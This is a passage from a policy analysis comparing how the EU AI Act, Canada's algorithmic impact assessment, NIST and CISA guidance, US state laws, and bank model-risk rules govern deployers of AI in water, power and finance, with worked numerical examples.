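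McCann FitzGerald notes that a system already in use before 2 December 2027 stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities that use such a system, however, have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private water company that installed its system in November 2027 could run it for years without any of the duties in the table.

### Guidance and standards so far

The Commission was supposed to publish its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out on 19 May. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and standards were missing. As of early December 2026, the main items stand as follows.

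| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Guidelines on transparency | Adopted in July 2026 |
| Guidelines on classifying high-risk systems | Draft of May 2026 |
| Guidance on serious incidents | Draft |
| Template for the rights assessment | Draft of November 2026, open for comment until 15 January 2027 |
| Guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers | Promised for 2026, apparently not yet published |
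| Guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain | In preparation |
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | One published in October 2026, the rest in development |

The European Commission's finished *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) are of little use to the water company because they concern matters such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The company most needs the guidelines on deployers' duties, which *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists among the Commission's plans for the year. Those guidelines could explain how much training makes an operator competent, how often to check the system's performance, and what evidence should lead a company to suspend it.

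A provider that follows the technical standards gets a legal presumption that it complies with the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The one standard they have published covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. Deployers will benefit indirectly if the standards lead suppliers to test and describe their products in similar ways, because buyers could then compare the products.

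Who writes the standards is also disputed. On 27 November the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the Act leaves "acceptable" risk undefined, the people who draft the standards may influence what counts as acceptable.

### The fundamental rights assessment

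Before using a high-risk system, some deployers must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. *Article 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It exempts critical infrastructure, so the water company does not need this assessment.

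The exemption from Article 27 fits poorly with the draft guidance on incidents, which gives the example of AI that manages a power supply and discriminates against low-income areas. AI that manages a water supply could do something similar by repeatedly lowering the pressure in one poor district to protect the old pipes there. The water company would have to report this as a rights violation, although it had no duty under Article 27 to look for the problem in advance.

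A city that uses AI to help decide who qualifies for housing benefit would need a rights assessment. The assessment has to describe how and how often the city will use the system, which groups the system could affect, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The city then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, but it does not have to wait for approval. Under a provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, if the city's data protection assessment already covers part of this, the rights assessment adds what is missing.

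The Commission published a draft template on 16 November. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the template's questions follow the structure of Article 27, and deployers will have to use the final version. An explanatory notice covers who needs an assessment and when. The Commission invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems, which should show whether ordinary staff can answer the questions.

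Article 27 requires a description of the risks but provides no scale for rating them and no level of risk at which the city must abandon the system. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which the law professor Alessandro Mantelero prepared for EU-funded researchers, provides a method but is not official guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. Averaging could hide the worst problem. If the benefit system wrongly rejected disabled applicants, strong protection of their personal data would not make up for it.

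Deployers can also use a free desktop tool that rates four risk indicators for each affected right, released by APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority (Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). For public authorities, ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the assessment into five phases. A city that uses any of these will still have to complete the Commission's template.

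### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government, by contrast, uses a scored questionnaire. Departments that want to automate administrative decisions, fully or in part, must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which the Treasury Board Secretariat provides online. Some questions add risk points, for example when a decision is hard to reverse. Others add mitigation points for measures such as consulting experts or testing the data for bias.

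The raw score is the number of risk points as a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% of the raw score. The result determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above 75%.

Suppose a department wants AI to decide applications for a disability benefit and gets 110 of 200 risk points (the totals are invented). Its raw score is 55%, or Level III. It also gets 41 of 50 mitigation points, which is 82%, so it earns the deduction:

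110 × 0.85 = 93.5

93.5 ÷ 200 ≈ 47%

The system moves down to Level II, where it can decide without direct human involvement. If the department had earned 39 mitigation points instead of 41, it would have received no deduction and the system would have stayed at Level III, where a person must make the final decision.

The deduction is also the same whether a department earns 80% of the mitigation points or all of them, even if its measures don't address the most serious risk. A department could earn it through good documentation and privacy controls while doing little about wrongful refusals. The risk priority numbers in FMECA have a similar weakness.

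Another objection is that the department scores its own project. In *Assembling Accountability* (2021), Moss, Watkins and colleagues argue that an impact assessment cannot hold an organisation to account unless an outside body can judge it and demand changes. The Canadian rules partly meet this condition. Departments must publish their results and, from Level II upwards, have experts review the system, although the experts may work elsewhere in government. These checks also depend on departments completing the form. In 2021 The Globe and Mail reported that the Department of National Defence had used AI tools in a recruitment campaign without completing it.

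Canada's method specifies what follows from a department's answers, and Article 27 does not. An official with no background in human rights law can see that Level III requires a human decision. Article 27's open-ended questions leave more room to describe an unusual harm that no questionnaire anticipated, but they take more skill to answer well, and a vague answer has no automatic consequence. There seems to be no study of whether systems that score high under Canada's method cause more harm than those that score low.

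### Whether people catch the system's mistakes

Human oversight is the main control the Act gives deployers. Article 26 requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority". Recent experiments suggest that people who meet this description still accept a lot of wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who saw the unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was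 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 21).

That average includes three cases on which both groups saw the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. The trial was small and used written cases, so the figure may not hold in a clinic or a control room. Better models will make fewer mistakes than the researchers planted, but people may check less carefully when the advice is nearly always right.

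In a larger experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, they tended to put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI.

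The design of the task also affects how well people catch AI errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task under randomly varied conditions. Requiring people to correct each error they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who favoured automation.

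The promised guidelines could turn these findings into specific advice. If the night operator at the water company has to fill in a form each time she rejects a command, she has a reason to let doubtful commands through. The company could let her reject a command with a single button and ask her to explain at the end of the shift. It could also write down in advance when she should override the system, for example when two neighbouring sensors disagree by more than a set amount. And it could promise not to penalise her for mistakes made out of caution.

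Regulators could also ask deployers, through guidance, to measure oversight instead of assuming that it works. The company could plant errors in a simulator and count how many its operators catch. If they caught all of 14 varied errors, the company could be 95% confident that they catch at least 80% of similar ones. The real rate could be lower, because operators are likely to be more alert in a test than at four in the morning. The company could still compare the result with the supplier's assumptions, and a poor result would show that it needed an automatic limit on the valves.

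### Listed requirements and a safety case

The water company could carry out every duty in Article 26 and still have an unsafe system. Suppose that some of its iron mains are 80 years old and burst at pressures that are harmless in modern pipes. If the supplier's instructions do not mention old iron, the company can follow them exactly, train its operators and keep its logs, and a main could still burst. The company must suspend the system once it has reason to suspect a serious risk, but the AI Act does not require it to argue beforehand that the system is safe on these pipes. Other laws may fill some of the gap. The EU's Drinking Water Directive, for example, requires water suppliers to assess the risks in their supply systems.

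A safety case would start from the local claim, which might be that the AI cannot raise the pressure in the old district above a stated limit, even if a sensor freezes. The company might argue that a mechanical relief valve opens at that limit whatever the software commands, and give test results for the valve as evidence. A reader could then ask when the company last tested the valve, or whether the limit came from a survey of the oldest pipes. An inspector checking compliance with Article 26 has less reason to ask either question.

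Listed requirements are still easier for an inspector to check, because judging a safety case takes expertise that regulators may lack. They also take deployers less work to meet, and the missing documents in English hospitals show that many deployers do not write a safety case even when a standard requires one. No one knows yet whether European deployers will do better with a list, because the duties do not apply for another year.

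The two approaches can work together because the Act requires suppliers to disclose much of the information a deployer needs for a safety case. The water company could take the tested accuracy and known failure conditions from the Article 13 instructions, add what its engineers know about the pipes, and write a short argument for each district. It would then have a record of the assumptions to check whenever the supplier sends an update.

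## The US framework: voluntary guidance for power, water and transport operators

An American water company that bought the same pressure-control system would face no federal equivalent of Article 26. Its main guidance would be the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST does not regulate power, water or transport companies and cannot fine them for ignoring the framework. Some infrastructure has binding federal rules, such as the security standards for the power grid, but regulators did not write them with AI in mind.

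### Govern, map, measure and manage

NIST published the framework in January 2023, under a 2020 Act of Congress. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) describes it as voluntary and open to organisations of any size in any sector. It divides risk management into four functions:

- Govern covers the policies, responsibilities and habits of the whole organisation.
- Map means working out what a system is for, who could be affected and what could go wrong.
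- Measure means testing the system and tracking the risks found.
- Manage means deciding what to do about those risks, including whether to use the system at all.

NIST divides the functions into 72 subcategories, most of which describe a result the organisation should reach, such as having documented how much risk it will tolerate. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests actions for each subcategory. Organisations can use as many or as few of these suggestions as they like.

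A "profile" adapts the framework to a particular sector or technology. In July 2024 NIST issued one for generative AI. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the profile helps organisations identify the risks unique to generative AI and proposes actions to manage them.

NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These deletions would make little difference to a power company, which has to plan for hotter summers anyway, and they add no test or threshold. The vocabulary may also change, because NIST has begun to use the term "super intelligence" in its communications under an executive order of 29 September 2026, according to NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*.

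### The planned profile for critical infrastructure

In April 2026 NIST announced that it would develop a profile on trustworthy AI for operators of critical infrastructure. The US government recognises 16 such sectors, and ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) names energy, water and transportation among those the profile will address. The two-page *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines the profile's scope. It would cover ordinary business computing as well as operational technology, meaning the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Examples in the note include plant monitoring, autonomous vehicles, AI agents that respond to cyberattacks, and software that manages the power demand of data centres in an emergency.

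The profile is meant to help operators turn their needs into requirements that a supplier can act on. Going by the concept note, an operator might ask for:

- the same output whenever the inputs are the same (deterministic behaviour)
- an explanation of each recommendation
- a gradual and visible loss of performance when conditions worsen, with an alert to staff
- a safe state when the system fails
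- evidence that the system resists deliberately misleading inputs
- an "AI bill of materials", which lists the components of the product

These requests would need more detail before they could go into a contract. A deterministic forecasting program, for example, could give the same wrong answer every time. Its mistakes would be easier to reproduce and investigate, but no less frequent. A bill of materials could show that two products contain the same underlying model, which would help an operator spot a common-cause failure, but it would not show how often that model is wrong.

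The profile would not oblige a supplier to answer. A large utility can switch to another supplier, but a small town with one bidder has little leverage. Standard wording for these requests could still help the town, because a supplier that receives the same request from hundreds of customers has more reason to answer properly.

NIST has set up a mailing list and invited operators and suppliers to contribute, but eight months after the concept note it does not appear to have published a draft.

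### An electricity operator works through the framework

Suppose a regional grid operator wants to replace its method of forecasting demand with an AI model from an outside supplier. The operator uses each day's forecast to decide how many power stations should be ready the next day. If the forecast is too high, customers pay for power stations they did not need. If it is much too low, the operator may have to cut off power to some customers.

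| Function | What the operator would do | What it would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Name a manager who answers for the forecast; plan for the supplier's system going down | How much risk of a shortage to tolerate |
| Map | List who relies on the forecast, which data it needs, and what weather the training data lacked | When the list is complete |
| Measure | Compare forecasts with actual demand in conditions like those on its own grid | Which errors to count, over how many days, and what result is good enough |
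| Manage | Decide whether to start using the model; give someone the power to switch it off | What result would justify either decision |

Which forecasting method looks better can depend on how the operator measures error. In this invented example, demand peaks at about 10,000 megawatts (MW) and the operator keeps 1,200 MW in reserve. It tests its old method and an AI model on 1,000 past days. The old method is wrong by 300 MW on average and underestimates demand by more than the reserve on one day. The AI model is wrong by only 200 MW on average, but it underestimates demand by more than the reserve on five days, most of them during cold snaps unlike anything in its training data.

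The AI model's average error is a third lower, but it has five times as many bad days, when the error is large enough that it could black out a city. A supplier would naturally advertise the average. The framework asks organisations to measure their most significant risks first, which should lead a careful operator to count the bad days. It does not specify how many days to test, and 1,000 may be too few. If the two methods were equally likely to cause a bad day, the AI model would still cause at least five of the six bad days about 11% of the time.

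The operator also needs to know how many bad days are acceptable. NIST deliberately leaves this open because tolerable risk differs between industries and uses. The operator could use a target from the electricity industry, where many American grid planners aim for supply to fall short on no more than one day in ten years. The AI model's five days in 1,000 would come to about 18 days in ten years, though using up the reserve need not cause a blackout if neighbouring grids have power to spare.

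Proving that a model meets such a target is another matter. To show with 95% confidence that bad days occur no more than once in 3,650, the operator would need about

3 × 3,650 = 10,950 days

without one, or 30 years. Even an operator with records that old could not rely on them, because demand looked different before rooftop solar panels and electric cars. It would have to argue from other safeguards, for instance by holding extra reserve whenever the AI model and the old method disagree by more than 500 MW. Layer-of-protection analysis is one way to add up such safeguards, but an operator can follow the NIST framework without using that method or any other in particular.

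### From forecasting to control

The operator might next want to let AI control equipment directly, for example by charging and discharging large batteries to keep the grid stable. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners released more specific guidance for this, covering AI in operational technology (NSA, 2025). Nine agencies from seven countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, took part.

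*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA and ASD's ACSC, sets out four principles: operators should understand AI and its risks, consider whether it suits the particular use, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe measures. The agencies advise operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before turning to AI. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

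The agencies distinguish between AI that gives advice and AI that controls equipment. Staff can review advice, such as a forecast, through the same process they use for any other proposed change. When AI acts on equipment directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices, so the agencies recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. Where AI does change how equipment behaves, they suggest points at which a person must step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from a separate sensor or a change in the state of the plant.

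A battery may have to respond to a fault in less than a second, which is too fast for an operator to approve the command. The grid company could instead limit the AI's commands with a simple guard, like those Adelard describes for nuclear sites. The operator would then decide when to change the limit or take the AI out of service.

The agencies recommend that every process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. They advise operators to set the thresholds for switching back in advance and to explain in their emergency plans how to bypass or replace the AI. The guidance gives no values for the thresholds, so operators have to work them out themselves. The grid operator, for example, might return to its old forecast after two errors above 800 MW in a month, but it would have to keep the old method running to do so.

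The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings or a machine's vibration, so that they keep the skills needed for manual control. Organisations' current ability to operate manually looks weak. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The question was not specifically about AI, and the answers are respondents' own estimates, but many fallback plans assume this ability.

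The agencies also recommend sending data from the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back into the network. The forecasting model could then receive meter readings, but a hacker who took over the model could not use it to open circuit breakers. The hacker could still falsify the forecast, so the operator would need to check it against another source.

### What to ask of suppliers, and a worked example

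Suppliers now build AI into some control equipment, so an operator can acquire it without intending to. The agencies advise operators to negotiate contracts that disclose any AI features and where the models run, restrict the supplier's use of operational data, and let the operator switch off AI features. A supplier should also warn its customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

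The guidance includes a fictional assessment of AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, which makes it more concrete than most of what NIST has published. The example sets precise targets for business benefits, with 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% higher equipment effectiveness, but for safety it requires only that false alarms be "rare". The only risk it names is that staff might replace equipment too early. It does not mention the more dangerous possibility that the AI misses a failing generator and staff postpone an inspection because they trust it.

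"Rare" also needs a number, because false alarms can swamp real ones. Suppose a company has 100 generators, one of which will fail in the next month. The AI detects 90% of coming failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy machines. In an average month it gives

1 × 0.9 = 0.9 correct alarms

99 × 0.05 ≈ 5 false alarms

so about 85% of its alarms are false, although a 5% error rate sounds low. Maintenance crews who find nothing wrong five times in six may stop looking carefully. The agencies do advise operators to compare false alarms with the rate of real failures, but their example leaves out the sum.

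### Speed, flexibility and the lack of a check

Voluntary guidance can be quick to produce. NIST issued its generative AI profile 20 months after ChatGPT's release, whereas the EU's high-risk duties, which Parliament and the Council had to negotiate, will not apply until December 2027. NIST can also revise a document without waiting for a legislature. But voluntary work can be slow too, as with the infrastructure profile.

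Flexibility is a better argument for voluntary guidance. A railway and a rural water company can put very different amounts of effort into the same four functions, and neither has to adopt a listed measure that makes no sense at its site. Operators may also discuss their problems more openly with an agency that cannot punish them. Security agencies in several countries can sign the same advice without first reconciling their laws.

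There seem to be no reliable figures on how many infrastructure operators use NIST's framework, or on whether those that do have fewer failures, although supporters often say that companies widely adopt voluntary frameworks. NIST collects examples of organisations using the framework, but examples chosen for publication cannot show how common its use is. A company can also say that it "follows" the framework after adopting a handful of the Playbook's suggestions, so even a high adoption figure would not show how much of the framework companies apply.

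The first objection to the framework is that it sets no threshold for acceptable risk. Two grid operators could complete all four functions, get the same test results and reach opposite decisions about using the AI forecast. Nobody outside either company would have to review the reasoning. A British nuclear operator also chooses its own methods, but an ONR inspector can reject its safety argument.

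Recent attacks on water systems suggest that many operators do not act on voluntary advice. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that hackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, or were connected to the internet when they should not have been. Security agencies had warned about these weaknesses for years. If operators did not follow free official advice to change a password, many of them will probably not follow voluntary guidance to carry out a four-part AI risk assessment. Small water companies often lack the staff to do either, and a legal duty would not by itself provide that staff.

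A mandate does not guarantee compliance either. Starks (2026), in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, reports that government auditors found federal agencies had not taken compulsory security steps for their operational technology. English hospitals' missing safety cases are another example. In both cases, having a requirement at least made it possible to count the failures.

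In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that the US has limited time to act, and that operators should build in resilience now, before AI becomes so embedded that reversing course is impractical or too expensive. They compare the adoption of AI with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The comparison is persuasive on cost, since replacing control equipment takes decades, but it does not show whether the measures should be compulsory.

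Guidance can also gain force without becoming law. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a separate profile on AI and cybersecurity. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says the profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and for people suing over poor security. A utility that ignored it might then have to explain why in court. But the growing number of voluntary documents can distract from binding rules. On 1 December 2026, the Department of Energy released a voluntary profile on cloud security for energy companies. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) notes that the profile names the mandatory grid security standards only once.

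Responsibilities after an AI incident are also unsettled. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work.

### Legal credit under state law

States can encourage companies to follow the framework by offering legal protection to those that do. Colorado passed the best-known law of this kind in 2024. It required deployers to take reasonable care when AI helped to make important decisions about consumers. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that deployers could demonstrate this care with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework.

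The Colorado AI Act never took effect. The governor signed its repeal on 14 May 2026, and the narrower replacement is due to apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Byte Back (2026) notes that the new law drops the old defence and instead gives companies 60 days to correct a violation after the state notifies them.

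Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework. The statute seems to require both conditions, although DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance alone as a safe harbour.

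This protection would help the grid operator little. The Texas law prohibits, among other things, deliberately encouraging self-harm, intentional unlawful discrimination and government social scoring. A blackout caused by a bad forecast would break none of these rules, so the operator would not need a defence under this law. The defence also applies only to cases that the state's attorney general brings under the same law, which carry penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot correct, so it would not stop a hospital from suing the operator for negligence.

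Montana regulates AI in critical infrastructure directly, imposing a duty on deployers but offering no reward for compliance. Under the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), a deployer whose AI controls all or part of a critical facility must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers NIST's framework. The deployer must do this "after deploying the system", which is too late for the policy to inform the decision to switch the AI on. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that the original bill would also have required deployers to be able to disable the AI and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

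## Banks and insurers: managing the risk of models they did not build

Banks used statistical models to decide who could borrow long before today's AI, and their supervisors expect them to manage the risk that a model is wrong. This work, called model risk management, is more detailed than anything in the NIST framework. Bank examiners can also ask to see it, whereas no outsider has to review how a power company followed NIST's advice.

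The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) set out the best-known version in April 2011, in guidance called SR 11-7. It defined a model broadly, as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Model risk could come from errors in the model, or from staff using a sound model for a purpose it did not suit, as might happen if they used a good mortgage default model for credit cards.

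### Managing a bought credit model

Suppose a bank buys an AI model that estimates how likely a person is to default on a personal loan within a year. The supplier trained it on data about other lenders' customers and will not share the code. The figures in this example are invented.

The bank first records the model in an inventory, with its purpose, owner, supplier, known weaknesses and date of last review. If the supplier later announces a fault, the bank can look up every product that uses the model. English hospitals without such an inventory could not tell which safety documents they lacked.

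The bank then assigns the model to a tier according to how much depends on it and how complex it is. The credit model goes in the top tier, because an error could cost millions or shut thousands of people out of borrowing. A model that predicts how much cash a branch will need goes near the bottom and gets a lighter review.

Next comes validation by people who neither built nor chose the model. SR 11-7 asked for "effective challenge", which requires reviewers with enough skill to find faults, no stake in approving the model, and enough influence to get it changed. They examine the model's reasoning and data, then compare its predictions with what happened. If the model gives 2,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, the bank should expect 60 defaults. The standard deviation, a measure of how far chance alone usually moves the total, is

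√(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 7.6

If 85 borrowers default, that is more than three standard deviations above the model's prediction, and the model probably underestimates the risk that this bank's customers will default. This calculation assumes that borrowers default independently. If a large local employer had closed, many could have defaulted together, and the reviewers would have to rule that out before concluding that the model is at fault.

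SR 11-7 called for banks to validate the models they bought as well as those they built. Banks were to obtain evidence of how the supplier had developed and tested the model, and to check its results on their own customers. Where a supplier withheld the code, the bank would rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing one input to see whether the output moves sensibly) and on benchmarking against another model. The bank also needed a plan in case the supplier withdrew the product.

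Validation can lead to limits on use. The bank might use the model to decide only on loans below £10,000, or not use it for self-employed applicants if the training data included few of them.

The last step is monitoring, which is awkward here because a default can take a year to appear. Banks therefore also watch for changes in who is applying. A common measure is the population stability index, which divides applicants into bands by score and adds up, across the bands,

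(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

| Score band | Share when the bank bought the model | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Middle | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |

The total is 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and a higher one suggests that the model may no longer fit. The index can miss drift if the same kinds of people apply but a rise in interest rates makes more of them default. But the bank can calculate it every week from the scores alone, without the supplier's help. The factory with the pallet vehicle had no agreed measure of this kind.

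Following these steps does not guarantee a good result. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new model to measure the risk of a credit derivatives portfolio. They knew staff ran it by hand through spreadsheets, and accepted a promise to automate it later. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which roughly halved the volatility it measured. The bank lost more than $6 billion on the portfolio that year. The traders' huge positions caused the loss, but the model made those positions look safer than they were.

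### The American guidance of 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new text is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, the new guidance keeps the old framework's foundations but is less prescriptive and ties effort more closely to risk. It still includes independent challenge and oversight of suppliers, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

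The new guidance puts much less pressure on banks to comply. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". A reviewer who wants to delay a profitable model can no longer warn colleagues that an examiner will object simply because the bank departed from the guidance.

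The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains. It covers the credit model, which is neither, but not a chatbot that explains to customers why the bank refused them a loan. The bank must still obey consumer law when it uses such a chatbot.

The exclusion has some justification, but it leaves banks without a specified method for the systems they are least able to inspect. Reviewers can compare a predicted default rate with actual defaults, but an AI-drafted letter has no single correct version to compare it with, and a supplier may change the underlying model every few months. Applying the old procedure to such systems might create a lot of paperwork without making them much safer. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) notes that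 the agencies plan to request information about generative and agentic AI, an early step towards guidance.

### How well British firms know what they buy

British supervisors have kept generative AI within their general approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, issued model risk principles in 2023. The principles do not single out any technology, but the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services*. They apply to banks allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Insurers follow separate rules.

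The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, published their fourth survey of AI on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms replied, of which 105 completed the full version. Generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that firms listed, so guidance that excluded it, as the American guidance does, would leave out more than half of them.

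Suppliers now provide many of the AI systems that matter most to UK financial firms, according to survey figures in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026).

| Share supplied by third parties | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Systems that firms rated highly material | 35% | 53% |

In 2024 firms were about as likely to buy an important system as an unimportant one. Two years later they bought more than half of the important ones and about 38% of the rest. A different mix of respondents may explain part of the change, since the earlier survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered only 118 firms. Each firm also decides for itself which systems are important enough to count as highly material, and ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems in the new survey.

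Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they had developed themselves. About 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Since 24% and 81% total more than 100%, some firms presumably reported both. Relying on a supplier's word is less worrying if the firm also tests the product on its own customers, but Wraight's figures do not show how many firms did.

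A contract can entitle a bank to compensation after a model fails, but the bank cannot learn from it how often the model will fail. The compensation may also not cover the main loss. If a fraud detection system wrongly freezes 3,000 accounts on payday, some customers may be unable to pay their rent, and a refund of the bank's licence fee for the month would not cover that harm.

The most common governance difficulty was applying model risk principles to suppliers' models, reported by 54% of respondents, and 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on buying AI. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. A bank can do much of that monitoring without the supplier, so supplier secrecy does not fully explain the gap.

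### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA has long said it will not write rules specifically for AI. Firms liked this position but struggled to tell how existing rules applied in new situations, according to *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (LawFuel, 2026), an article from the law firm Latham & Watkins. Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of 2026. But most participants in industry roundtables held by the PRA did not yet see a need for detailed AI rules, according to the law firm TLT. A firm can oppose new rules and still want to know what a supervisor would accept under the existing ones.

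On 19 October, the FCA responded with examples in *AI in financial services* (2026), drawn from its supervision, its discussions with industry and the schemes in which firms test AI with its support. The examples cover the treatment of customers (especially vulnerable ones), governance and accountability, and operational resilience (keeping services running when something fails). O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports that the FCA also sees a risk of firms depending too heavily on their suppliers.

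Two invented pairs, which are not taken from the FCA's page, show how an example can help where a principle does not.

| Principle | Good practice | Poor practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver good outcomes for customers, including vulnerable ones | An insurer checks each month how often its claims chatbot fails customers who have told it about memory problems, and compares this with everyone else | The insurer tracks only average customer satisfaction |
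| Stay resilient if a supplier fails | A bank switches off its bought-in fraud detection for a day in a rehearsal and counts how many payments staff can check by hand | The bank relies on a contract that promises 99.9% availability |

An insurer could believe that it met the first principle while looking only at the average. The example specifies which group to examine, what comparison to make and how often to repeat it. In the second pair, the plausible mistake is to rely on a high availability figure. A service that is available 99.9% of the time can still be down for almost nine hours a year, and those hours could all fall on the Friday before Christmas. If the rehearsal shows that staff can check only 400 of 6,000 payments, the bank knows that it needs a simpler automatic backup.

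Examples of poor practice are particularly useful because firms rarely publish their own mistakes. A supervisor sees many firms and can describe a failure without naming the firm responsible.

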